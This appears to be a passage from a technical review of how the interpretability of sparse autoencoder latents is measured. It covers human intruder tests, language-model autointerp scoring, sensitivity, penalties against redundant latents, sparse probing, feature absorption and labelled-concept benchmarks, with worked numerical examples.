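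Scores that depend on a written description of the latent agreed less well with human judgment. In one such method, a language model reads the description and decides whether a marked token activates the latent. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the human scores. When the model instead decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage, the correlation was 0.50. A low-compute method that only checked whether a small text-embedding model placed the passages close together had a correlation of 0.48. Some of the difference is expected because only Claude did the same task as the people. A clear latent can also get a low score because its description is bad.

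These correlations come from one small language model and two raters who designed the test. They support using a language model to rank latents like these, but people without experience of SAEs might find different latents clear.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) tested descriptions directly by having three annotators each read descriptions of 50 SAE latents. For each latent, they used the description to choose between two texts with similar meanings, one that activated the latent strongly and one that didn't activate it at all. With descriptions from the paper's own method, they chose the activating text for an average of 43.67 latents, or 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. This was better than with any other method tested. The similar texts make this test harder than one with a random intruder. However, all the methods described existing latents, so the comparison shows which descriptions are best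 but doesn't show whether sparsity made the latents meaningful.

### What human judgments miss

Judges usually see the inputs on which a feature is strongest, and these tend to be the clearest. Paulo and Belrose avoided this by sorting each latent's activations into ten bands by strength and drawing all four active passages from the same band. Human accuracy was 78% in the strongest bands and 65% overall. Accuracy on weak activations was still well above chance, so they weren't just noise. But a study that used only the strongest examples would have made the latents look clearer than they are. The word-vector studies with human judges had this limitation, because they used only the few words with the most extreme values.

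A latent may even respond to different things at different activation strengths. In another version of the test, all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different band of activation strength. If a latent only marked whether one concept was present, the odd passage should be impossible to find. The language model Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when the other four passages were among the strongest and the odd one was among the weakest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the latents can't be both monosemantic and binary. When the four passages were weak and the odd one was strong, the model did no better than chance, so the latents didn't behave like simple scales of intensity either.

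The intruder test also rarely detects feature absorption. The active passages for the "mammal" latent that no longer fires on pigs might be about dogs, whales, horses and bats, so a judge would easily spot an intruder about taxes. The judge would have trouble only if the intruder was about pigs, because all five passages would then be about mammals. If a tenth of all texts mention mammals and a hundredth mention pigs, only about 1 in 91 randomly chosen intruders would be about pigs. The latent could therefore score almost 100% while failing to fire on a tenth of the texts that mention mammals. The test shows whether the inputs that activate a latent have something in common, but not whether the latent fires on every input that shares it.

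A forced choice makes it less likely that a plausible story will count as understanding the feature, but it doesn't rule this out. The workers who rejected "taxis" had a plausible story about politics, and many of the annotators who unanimously chose the wrong word in Musil and Mareček's study presumably had a plausible story too. Their answers were correctly scored as wrong, but a study that asked people whether they saw a theme might have counted these stories as successes.

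People's reports of their own understanding can be just as misleading. In Ross and colleagues' task with a single hidden latent, workers rated their confidence, and whether the latent made sense, almost the same for the true factors as for the entangled autoencoder. When ten students thought aloud while using the sliders on MNIST, their reports did differ between the models, and on average about 20% of them could name any given latent of the autoencoder. Self-reports may therefore be more informative after someone has had to use the feature.

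Coherence is also different from relevance. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), 42 participants looked for intruders among highlighted pieces of text. They also rated concepts from 1 to 5, once for whether the pieces had a consistent meaning and once for whether the concept was related to the task. A concept could rate high on coherence and low on relevance, and an intruder score measures only coherence.

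A feature can also be real but unfamiliar to the judge. One of Musil and Mareček's independent components had high values for the surnames of famous people called David. A judge who didn't recognise the names would see a seemingly random list and have to guess. In Chang and colleagues' early experiments, success depended too much on encyclopedic knowledge, so they removed all proper nouns from their texts before training the models. This made the test fairer to the workers but excluded features based on proper nouns from the study.

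Specialist features raise the same difficulty. The words that link Oyama and colleagues' components for DNA and for acids include "ribose", "phosphodiester" and "pyrimidine", which a biochemist would group at once but most other people would not. Some features may have no name in any field. One of the students using the MNIST sliders felt that a latent was doing something definite but couldn't describe it: "you know what you mean but there's not an agreed upon word for it". Such a feature can still score well on an intruder test if the judge sees the pattern, but otherwise it gets the same score as noise.

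## Language models as judges of features

Much of the evidence for sparsity as a proxy comes from language-model judges, which can score millions of latents without labelled concepts. A latent's *autointerp score* measures how accurately the judge predicts where the latent fires from a written description of it.

### From firing texts to a score

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in 2023 to explain single neurons. Cunningham and colleagues then applied it to SAE latents in four steps:

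1. Run the language model on 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text and record the latent's value at every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest values, show five of them to GPT-4 along with the values, and ask it to describe when the latent fires.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the value at every token of ten other fragments, five with high values and five chosen at random.
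4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

This version is called *simulation*. The first five latents in one dictionary had scores between −0.11 and 0.57. The latent described as "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and the one described as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. A low score doesn't prove that a latent is meaningless, because GPT-4 may have described it badly or GPT-3.5 may have applied a good description badly.

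A high score can also mislead, because the test mixes fragments with high values and fragments with low ones. Suppose a latent alternates between 6 and 10 throughout passages full of numbers and is 0 everywhere else. A judge that recognises only the topic might predict 8 for every token in those passages and 0 elsewhere. If half the tokens come from each kind of passage, its correlation is 0.94, even though it predicts none of the variation within a passage.

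*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) treats a description as a classifier that only has to separate texts on which the latent fires from texts on which it doesn't. In *detection*, the judge reads the description and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a text. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the text are marked, and the judge predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the latent fires.

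Detection and fuzzing cost much less than simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 latents on 100 texts each would cost about $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. Fuzzing scores also matched human ratings of the descriptions somewhat better.

The lower cost lets researchers test weak activations as well as strong ones. For each latent, Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts on which it fired, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 on which it did not. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples were better at ruling out non-firing texts but missed more of the texts on which the latent fired weakly.

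In fuzzing, the judge may fail to reject wrongly marked texts. The research group EleutherAI described an early version in 2024 that used 50 correctly marked texts and 20 wrongly marked ones for each latent. The judge did well on the correctly marked texts but very poorly on the others. A judge that accepted every text would be right 71% of the time, so EleutherAI reported *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of text. That judge's balanced accuracy would be 50%.

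### What a balanced test hides

Using equal numbers of firing and non-firing texts in the test creates another problem, because most latents fire rarely. Suppose a judge is right about 45 of 50 firing texts and 45 of 50 non-firing texts, for a score of 0.90, and the latent fires on 1 of every 1,000 texts. In a collection of 100,000 texts, the judge would find 90 of the 100 firing texts but also wrongly pick a tenth of the other 99,900, or 9,990. Only 90 of its 10,080 predicted firings would be correct, or about 0.9%.

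| How often the latent fires | Balanced score | Predicted firings that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 texts | 0.90 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.90 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.09% |

The bottom row is not extreme. Paulo and colleagues say that a typical SAE latent fires in fewer than 0.01% of the relevant contexts.

How much this matters depends on how someone uses the description. If they see the latent fire and conclude that the text fits the description, they will be right 90% of the time, however rare the latent is. But if the latent is rare, they will nearly always be wrong to expect it to fire on a text that fits the description. Balanced scores also make latents easier to compare, since a rare latent doesn't score lower just for being rare. But it's hard to tell from them how much text fits a description without activating the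 latent.

Random non-firing texts are also too easy. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "stop after don't" is too narrow, and the test will catch this because the judge will miss the firing texts with "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but the test may well not catch that. Suppose 1% of all texts contain "stop" and the latent fires on a tenth of those. A random sample of 50 non-firing texts will then contain no "stop" 64% of the time. In those cases the broad description can get a perfect score, even though nine in ten of the texts that fit it don't activate the latent.

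Non-firing texts that are harder to distinguish from firing ones would help. EleutherAI tried taking such texts from latents with similar directions, but put the results in an appendix because the method didn't properly account for latents that fire together.

### Sparse dictionaries against ICA, PCA and neurons

In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues used simulation to compare sparsity, independence and decorrelation directly. They studied Pythia-70M's residual stream, the running activation that each layer takes as input and adds to. At each layer, the same judge scored 150 features from each of five sources: an L1-trained SAE with 1,024 latents, ICA, principal component analysis (PCA), the model's own axes and random directions.

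The SAE's latents scored far higher than everything else in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. In layer 4 they scored about the same as the ICA components, and in the final layer they were barely better than the alternatives. ICA did best among the other methods. The model's own axes were no more interpretable than random directions.

Cunningham and colleagues repeated the scoring with only random fragments, since including the strongest fragments might make prediction too easy. All scores fell considerably, but the SAE still scored highest, with its clearest lead in the early layers. Random fragments are a harsh test for an SAE because ten of them contain only 640 tokens, in which a sparse latent may hardly fire. The SAE's lead is therefore probably not an artefact of choosing the strongest fragments.

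SAEs with fewer latents than the activation has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so the result is not an effect of dictionary size. Sparsity helped even without the extra dimensions that complicated the human study by Faruqui and colleagues.

ICA came second, which is consistent with Musil and Mareček's results on word vectors. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that sparsity and independence both work because they favour directions whose values are far from normally distributed. Across latents, skewness and kurtosis correlated with the autointerp score at only about 0.2, so most of the difference between clear and unclear latents must come from something else.

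The comparison was not quite even, because ICA was slow and learned from only about 4 million activations, while PCA had as many as the SAEs. It is also unclear why the SAEs' lead shrinks in later layers. SAEs may work less well there, or GPT-4 may be a worse judge, because it saw only the text that activates each latent, and later latents are often easier to explain by their effect on the next word.

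Later work has added evidence that SAE latents score higher than neurons, but has done less to resolve how they compare with ICA components. Paulo and colleagues tested larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with detection and fuzzing, and SAE latents again scored much higher than neurons. They then made the neurons sparser by counting only the most active ones at each token. This raised the neurons' scores, but they stayed well below the SAE's. Making the existing neurons sparser therefore closes some of the gap, and the SAE's choice of new directions probably accounts for much of the rest.

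Paulo and colleagues also found that SAEs with more latents had higher autointerp scores, whereas Cunningham and colleagues had found that size had little effect. Higher scores are not by themselves a good reason to train wider SAEs, because they don't cover everything that people want from a latent.

### Latents that miss similar texts

An autointerp test, like the intruder test, usually misses texts that a latent should fire on but doesn't, because a random sample of non-firing texts rarely includes any.

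One way to look for such gaps is to have a model write new texts that fit a description and check whether they activate the latent. EleutherAI did this for 300 latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2, and many descriptions didn't produce texts that activated their latents. But these failures could have come from the description, the writing model or the latent.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test latents without using descriptions of them. They prompt GPT-4.1-mini with 15 short texts on which a latent fires and ask for ten new ones of the same kind. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

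They first studied an SAE with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents they tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 latents with an autointerp score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth. A high autointerp score does not reveal this problem. Across all the latents tested, the correlation between autointerp score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

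When a latent doesn't fire on a new text, that may be correct, because the text may lack what the latent's original activating examples had in common. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with examples that had activated a latent. Of these, 62 were new texts on which the latent had failed to fire, 24 were real texts on which it had fired, and 16 had been written for a different latent. The annotators, who included one of the paper's authors, didn't know which was which. They rated 79% of the 62 new texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real texts, and only one of the 62 "unrelated". They rated all 16 texts written for other latents "weakly related" or "unrelated".

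The sample is small, but it supports the main claim well. The latent may still correspond to a real distinction in the model's activations that the annotators couldn't see. Even so, it doesn't match the concept a person would infer from its examples.

Sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider. It averaged 0.92–0.94, depending on L0, for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 for those with about a million, so the share of missed texts roughly doubled. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven SAE designs tested on smaller dictionaries, including Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested training is meant to prevent some of the problems that come with width.

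At a fixed width, less sparse SAEs (those with more active latents) also had higher sensitivity. Both trends remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often latents fire. Feature absorption would produce the same pattern. Tian and colleagues describe it as a special case of low sensitivity, but they didn't measure how much of the decline it explains.

The averages apply only to latents that were easy to test. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely and those that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened. This removed 51% of the latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one, so the two averages describe rather different selections. Rare latents and latents that need a long context could be better or worse than those tested.

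### Penalties for distinct latents

A dictionary can also have faults that scores for individual latents don't show. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched the latents of separately trained SAEs and found many without a close counterpart. These unmatched latents were often interpretable, which suggests that each SAE missed meaningful features that another found.

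Some researchers try to improve the whole dictionary by adding a penalty that makes its latents more distinct. Such a penalty is another proxy. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise each latent for pointing in nearly the same direction as another. With m latents and directions dᵢ, they add

γ × (1/m) Σᵢ (maxⱼ≠ᵢ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))²

to the loss, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Comparing all 65,536 latents with one another would take too long, so at each training step they split the latents at random into eight groups and look for the most similar latent within the group.

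The penalty discourages absorption. In the earlier example of mammals and pigs, the correct directions are perpendicular and add nothing to the sum. After absorption, the pig latent's direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the mammal direction, which adds 0.5 to the sum for each of the two latents.

On Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower than in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, but the autointerp score was about the same. The large improvement in the proxy did not noticeably improve how well a language model could describe and predict single latents.

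Other results were better. With 70 active latents, absorption was 65% lower, which is a semantic gain because the absorption test uses labelled concepts. *Composition*, the merging of independent features such as "red" and "square" into one latent, was 15% lower. This is weaker evidence of a semantic gain because Korznikov and colleagues measured composition by how easily a second SAE could rebuild the latents' directions from a smaller set, and directions that overlap less should be harder to rebuild whatever they mean.

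Nearly perpendicular directions alone are not evidence of meaning. OrtSAE's directions were about as far apart as those of a randomly initialised SAE, so an untrained dictionary would do at least as well on this proxy. Among the latents Tian and colleagues studied, a latent's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour had almost no correlation with its sensitivity (0.06).

Latents with similar directions can also behave differently. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that the cosine doesn't test whether two latents fire on the same tokens. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of OrtSAE. Its penalty depends only on the latents' directions, but absorption is a fault in when they fire. Their own penalty pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour, adds the norms of the two latents' activation vectors over a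 batch of texts, and weights the sum by the squared cosine.

To see how this differs from L1, suppose that in a batch of 1,000 texts, 100 mention mammals, 10 of those also mention pigs, and every feature has strength 1.

| | L1 over the batch | Sum of the two lengths | Weight | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct latents | 110 | 13.2 | 0 | 0 |
| After absorption | 104 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |

Unlike L1, which favours absorption, the new penalty favours the correct latents. Jin and colleagues show that the sum of lengths behaves this way only when the strength and frequency of the two features meet a condition, which held for 88% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they checked. They report less absorption and splitting with little loss of reconstruction accuracy.

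Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, penalises a latent if its direction is easy to build from a few shared parts. A small "meta SAE" with 1,800 latents learns to reconstruct the 20,480 directions of the main SAE. If d̂ᵢ is its reconstruction of direction dᵢ, the main SAE's loss gains the term

λ₂ × (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖²/σ²),

where n is the number of latents in the main SAE, λ₂ sets the strength of the penalty, and σ² sets how quickly it fades as the reconstruction gets worse. A perfectly reconstructed direction contributes 1 to the sum. With σ² = 1, a direction reconstructed with a squared error of 1 contributes 0.37.

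Levinson tried nine settings on GPT-2 large and chose one mainly for its low co-occurrence. Co-occurrence here means the absolute value of φ, the correlation between two latents' on-off firing patterns, averaged over all pairs. Lowering it is a form of decorrelation. It was about 0.00210 in the chosen SAE, 7.5% lower than the 0.00227 in an SAE trained without the penalty.

This reduction is smaller when measured against four other SAEs that Levinson trained without the penalty. The penalised SAE was only about 2% below their average co-occurrence of 0.00215. Levinson cites the small variation among the four as evidence that the effect is real, but the main baseline's co-occurrence was unusually high compared with theirs. At the strongest setting of λ₂, co-occurrence rose by 3–4%.

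Lower co-occurrence isn't clearly desirable. If mammals appear in a tenth of all texts and pigs in a hundredth, the correct latents for them have a φ of 0.30, because every pig is a mammal. After absorption, the two latents never fire together, and φ falls to −0.03. Absorption therefore improves the dictionary's score on this measure, although it makes the directions more similar. Choosing an SAE for low co-occurrence could mean choosing one with more absorption.

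Levinson treats autointerp as an independent check, which is reasonable because the setting wasn't chosen to improve autointerp scores. The judge saw two versions of a text, one real and one with the most active tokens replaced at random, and had to pick the real one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 with the penalty. If the scale is linear, the judge was right 62.4% of the time instead of 61.5%. The penalised SAE's latent scored higher in 51.6% of pairs when each latent was matched with the closest one in the other SAE.

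With more than 20,000 pairs, even a difference this small is statistically significant. But the pairs come from two trained SAEs, so the test doesn't measure how much the difference would vary if both were retrained. The same setting raised the score by 8.6% on Gemma 2 9B, but it was the only setting there with a clear gain, and those SAEs hadn't finished training.

The paper's examples are better evidence of a change in meaning. In the ordinary SAE, one latent fired on "too" in both "too hot" and "me too". The penalised SAE had a separate latent for each use. Levinson describes similar splits for "let", "cookies" and "flash", and most people would probably agree that baked cookies and browser cookies are different concepts.

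| Word | Score of the merged latent | Scores of the separate latents | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| too | 0.73 | 0.68, 0.17 | 0.43 |
| let | 0.64 | 0.65, 0.27, 0.50 | 0.47 |
| cookies | 0.49 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.54 | 0.48 |
| flash | 0.60 | 0.36, 0.73 | 0.54 |

But the separate latents scored lower on average than the merged latent for all four words. Even if these splits are improvements, they lower the autointerp score, so the small overall gain must come from other latents. The design of the test may explain the lower scores. A judge who knows that a latent fires on "too" only has to pick the version that still contains the word, so a latent that fires on both "too hot" and "me too" is easy to predict. The test could show that the separate latents are more meaningful only if the judge had to tell these two uses apart.

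## Matching features to labelled concepts

A test can show that a latent separates "too hot" from "me too" only if it treats the two uses of "too" as different. One way to ensure this is to have people first label every "too" as one use or the other. A researcher then checks whether a latent fires on one label but not the other. The result then depends on the labels instead of a written description of the latent.

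### Overlap with labelled image regions

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues applied this design to networks that classify images. They merged several image collections into one set with labels for more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels.

Each unit in such a network produces a coarse map of its activity across an image. Bau and colleagues gave every unit a threshold that its activity exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations. They enlarged the map to the size of the image and compared the region above the threshold with the region labelled as a concept, using a score called intersection over union:

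IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region).

The counts are totals over many images. A unit is a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

The threshold of 0.04 is low. If a unit's regions and the labels for "lamp" each cover 0.5% of all pixels, the unit passes with only 7.7% of its area on lamps, though that is still about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. The networks ranked in the same order at other thresholds. Human raters also checked labels for units in the last convolutional layer of a network called AlexNet. For units that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people.

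In the most important experiment for judging proxies, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of that layer's 256 units. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. Neither classification accuracy nor reconstruction error can show this drop.

Cunningham and colleagues later found that the axes of a language model's residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions. This is compatible with the AlexNet result, because AlexNet sets each unit's negative values to zero separately, which gives its axes a special role, while the residual stream has no such step.

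Bau and colleagues also trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training. It was about as accurate as the original (50.5% versus 50.0%) but had far fewer detectors. They suspect the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes, though they didn't test this.

### Sparse probing

In language models, the label usually applies to a whole text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used 113 sets of texts with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a place is in Manhattan or whether a headline ran on the front page. They applied sparse probing to the k latents whose average values differ most between "yes" and "no" texts, using logistic regression to turn a weighted sum of the k values into a probability.

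The score is the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Setting k above 1 allows for a concept that is spread across several latents.

A latent can track a label without representing the concept. One latent had an AUC of 0.82 for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that data set were more likely to end with a full stop. Another latent reached 0.78 for headlines from the Obama presidency, although its description was about strings of numbers.

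Errors in the labels can make a good latent look bad. One latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences had an AUC of only 0.76 on a standard data set. When Kantamneni and colleagues read the sentences on which the latent and the labels differed, many labelled as grammatical were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Where the vote and the labels differed, the latent matched the vote more often than an ordinary classifier trained on the original labels did.

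Kantamneni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether classifiers work better on SAE latents than on raw activations. They compared probes on 16 or 128 latents with five standard methods, including logistic regression on the full activation vector. To avoid favouring either side, they picked the method with the best validation score and tested it on new texts, once with the SAE probes among the options and once without.

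On Gemma-2-9B, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the choices slightly lowered the average score. SAE probes also had no advantage on average when there were few examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In a direct comparison with some labels deliberately flipped, they did no better than logistic regression.

An apparent success for SAE probes depended on a weak baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token of each text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of the data sets they tried. Taking each latent's highest value across all tokens raised that share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes were also given a good way to combine tokens.

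These comparisons test whether latents are useful, which is related to but different from whether they are meaningful. Ordinary logistic regression can use any direction in activation space, while a probe on 16 latents is limited to directions the SAE found. When the ordinary probe performs better, the activations contain the concept in a form that those latents capture less well. Sparser SAEs also gave worse probes at a given width, so lowering L0 did not help isolate these concepts.

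One latent seemed to stand for "living room". It identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. It represents something closer to an English expression than to a kind of room, which English labels alone would not have shown.

### Words that a latent misses

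Labels are especially useful for finding feature absorption because they identify every input on which a latent should fire. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues used the first letter of each word as the label. These labels need no manual annotation and are always correct.

They first trained an ordinary classifier on the activations to establish that the language model represents a word's first letter. They then used sparse probing to find the latents that best track each letter. One of these seems to mean "starts with S", but it doesn't fire on some words that start with S, such as "short". Another latent fires on "short" instead, and its direction includes part of the "starts with S" direction. The reconstruction still contains the letter information, but anyone who relied on the main latent would miss it.

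The absorption measure counts words for which the classifier recognises the letter, the main latents stay off, and another latent supplies the missing direction. The last condition distinguishes absorption from an unreliable latent, which accuracy alone can't do. If a latent fires on 90% of the words that start with S and on no others, its AUC is 0.95, whether the words it misses are random or are a few specific words for which other latents represent the letter.

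The "living room" latent also doesn't fire in some cases where its apparent concept is present. But Kantamneni and colleagues didn't check whether another latent fires instead in French, so the latent may be narrow rather than an example of absorption.

### Bird attributes and object labels

The most complete test with labelled concepts combines matching with controlled changes to the input. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues train SAEs on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They use bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and photographs of everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object.

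They reduce each latent to whether it fires on an image and compare this with each label. The simplest match is the latent with the highest F1 score for the label. But an SAE may split a concept among several latents, so they also build small groups, which they call coalitions:

1. Pick the latent that best matches the images carrying the label.
2. Remove the images on which it fires from the list still to be covered.
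3. Pick the latent that best matches what remains, and count the coalition as active whenever any of its latents fires.
4. Stop when another latent no longer raises the coalition's F1 score, or after three latents.

The choice in step 1 works best if precision counts for more than recall. Suppose 100 images show a horse. One latent fires on all of them and on 80 others, for an F1 of 0.71. Two more latents each fire on a different half of the horse images and on nothing else, for an F1 of 0.67 each. Choosing by F1 selects the broad latent, and the coalition stays at 0.71. Choosing by F0.5, which favours precision, selects one of the two precise latents and then the other, and the coalition reaches an F1 of 1.

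Coalitions matched the labels better than single latents did, but they only suit concepts that an SAE has split into separate cases. The paper's own motivating example is a striped belly, with one latent for stripes and another for the belly. Detecting a striped belly would require both latents to be active, but a coalition needs only one, so it would fire on any bird with stripes anywhere or a visible belly.

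Larger dictionaries also match labels better by chance, since there are more latents to choose from. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent may match a label only because it responds to something that tends to occur with the labelled property. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one labelled property. In 2,933 pairs, one attribute of a bird changes, for instance from a solid to a spotted breast. In 2,534 pairs, one kind of object disappears from a scene. People checked every scene pair but only some of the bird pairs, and about a tenth of the unchecked bird edits may be faulty.

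For every pair, the change in a coalition is its state after the edit minus its state before, where active is 1 and inactive is 0. Let Δadd be the average change for coalitions matched to the added attribute, and Δrem the average for those matched to the removed attribute. Then

TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem.

Suppose that in 100 edits from solid to spotted, the "spotted" coalition switches on 60 times and off 5 times, so Δadd is 0.55. If the "solid" coalition switches off 40 times and on 10 times, Δrem is −0.30 and the TAPAScore is 0.85. The highest possible score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where the edits add nothing.

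Klotz and colleagues then compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The matching score fell clearly for both controls, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. A common monosemanticity score, based on the similarity between images that activate the same latent, barely changed on either data set. Another monosemanticity score, computed by training a predictor to relate latents to labels, failed to separate trained from untrained SAEs on the birds but succeeded on the scenes. This is a serious weakness in both scores as measures of a whole SAE, though their designers meant them for single latents and it was Klotz and colleagues who averaged them across latents.

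Matching and TAPAScore often disagreed about how large a dictionary should be. These are the results for SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for the bird photographs, with between 128 and 4,096 latents:

| SAE | Match with bird attributes | Response to edited birds |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 latents, then falls | Follows the match |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256 latents, then falls | Follows the match |
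| TopK | Rises up to 2,048 latents | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| JumpReLU | Rises from 256 to 4,096 latents | Roughly stable |

On the scenes, the match with labels improved with dictionary size for all four designs before levelling off, while the response to edits eventually declined for every design except Matryoshka. The decline was generally weaker with DINOv2, so large dictionaries don't always have this problem. But someone who chose an SAE by its match with labels could easily pick one that responds worse when the labelled property changes.

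One of the paper's examples suggests why. In a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents, the latent that best matched "sports ball" fired most strongly on four tennis pictures, one of which showed no ball. Erasing the ball from a picture of a tennis court would probably leave this latent active. Subtracting the untrained score corrects for chance matches but not for concepts that occur together.

Coalitions matched to attributes that the edit should not have changed also switched on or off, in 21% of cases for the birds and 12% for the scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low. Switches in both directions cancel out in TAPAScore, so they can't produce a high score by themselves, but 21% still seems high for a test of selective response. Some of these switches may come from edits that changed more than they should have.

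They also varied sparsity directly, training TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents and between 8 and 128 active at a time. The match with bird attributes was best at 16 or 32 active latents and fell sharply above that. The match on the scenes was stable up to 32 and then fell. Sparsity therefore helped, but going below 16 active latents improved neither match. The bird photographs have about 32 labelled attributes each on average, so the result fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that L0 should suit the data instead of being as low as possible.

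### Dominant and duplicated latents

Zhang and Wang ask what a whole dictionary would look like if its latents matched concepts perfectly. They derive five criteria:

- **Monosemanticity:** no latent stands for more than one concept.
- **Non-redundancy:** no concept has more than one latent.
- **Completeness:** every concept has a latent.
- **No dead units:** every latent has a concept.
- **Per-input sparsity:** only a few latents are active for any one input.

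Zhang and Wang call a dictionary that meets all five criteria an *atomic interpretable unit* basis. Sparsity is the only criterion that doesn't follow from the match between latents and concepts. Its purpose is to keep explanations short. They measure completeness by reconstruction error, which is itself a proxy.

Their main finding concerns *dominance*, a latent's share of the total activation on an input:

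ρᵢ(x) = |hᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |hⱼ(x)|.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the activation, and in some SAEs more than 30%. Activation tended to be more concentrated in sparser SAEs. In GPT-2 Small, this held for 17 of 18 combinations of design and width. Zhang and Wang suggest that a stricter sparsity limit may work partly by suppressing minor latents instead of separating concepts more finely.

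To test monosemanticity, they sampled latents from each quarter of the dominance ranking. A language model read a description of each latent and ranked three texts by how strongly it expected them to activate the latent. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. It did worse on the most dominant quarter in 65% of SAEs. The gap was 5.9 points for BatchTopK SAEs, but Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had no such gap.

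The 2.3-point difference is small and depends on a language-model judge, so Zhang and Wang repeated the comparison on artificial activations built from 128 known concepts. They measured how much better each latent correlated with its best-matching concept than with its second-best. This margin was significantly smaller for the most dominant quarter of latents in 71 of 105 SAEs, so the judge alone is unlikely to have caused the original result. The differences between SAE designs did not carry over to the artificial data. All 15 JumpReLU SAEs showed the problem on that data, and Zhang and Wang attribute its absence in language models to the very high L0 of the JumpReLU SAEs they tested on those models.

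Dominant latents were also more likely to have duplicates. Zhang and Wang count two latents as redundant if the cosine similarity between their directions is at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Such partners may fire on different inputs, which Zhang and Wang call *feature sharding*. In an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, but the first fired 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only 7 times. Adding either direction to the activations usually raised the probability of the same next word.

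Tests that match each concept to a single latent can give a low score to a concept that is sharded across several. If four latents each cover a different quarter of a concept's occurrences without errors, each has perfect precision but an F1 score of only 0.4. All four combined would score 1. A low score for the best single latent therefore doesn't show that an SAE has missed the concept.

### Concepts that nobody labelled

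Labels cover only the concepts that someone annotated. Klotz and colleagues' method matches each of 312 bird attributes to a coalition of at most three latents, so it can match no more than 936 latents. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, at least 3,160 have no match. The matching score is an average over attributes, so it doesn't depend on whether the unmatched latents are noise or meaningful features that the labels don't cover. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched latents represent low-level properties or backgrounds.

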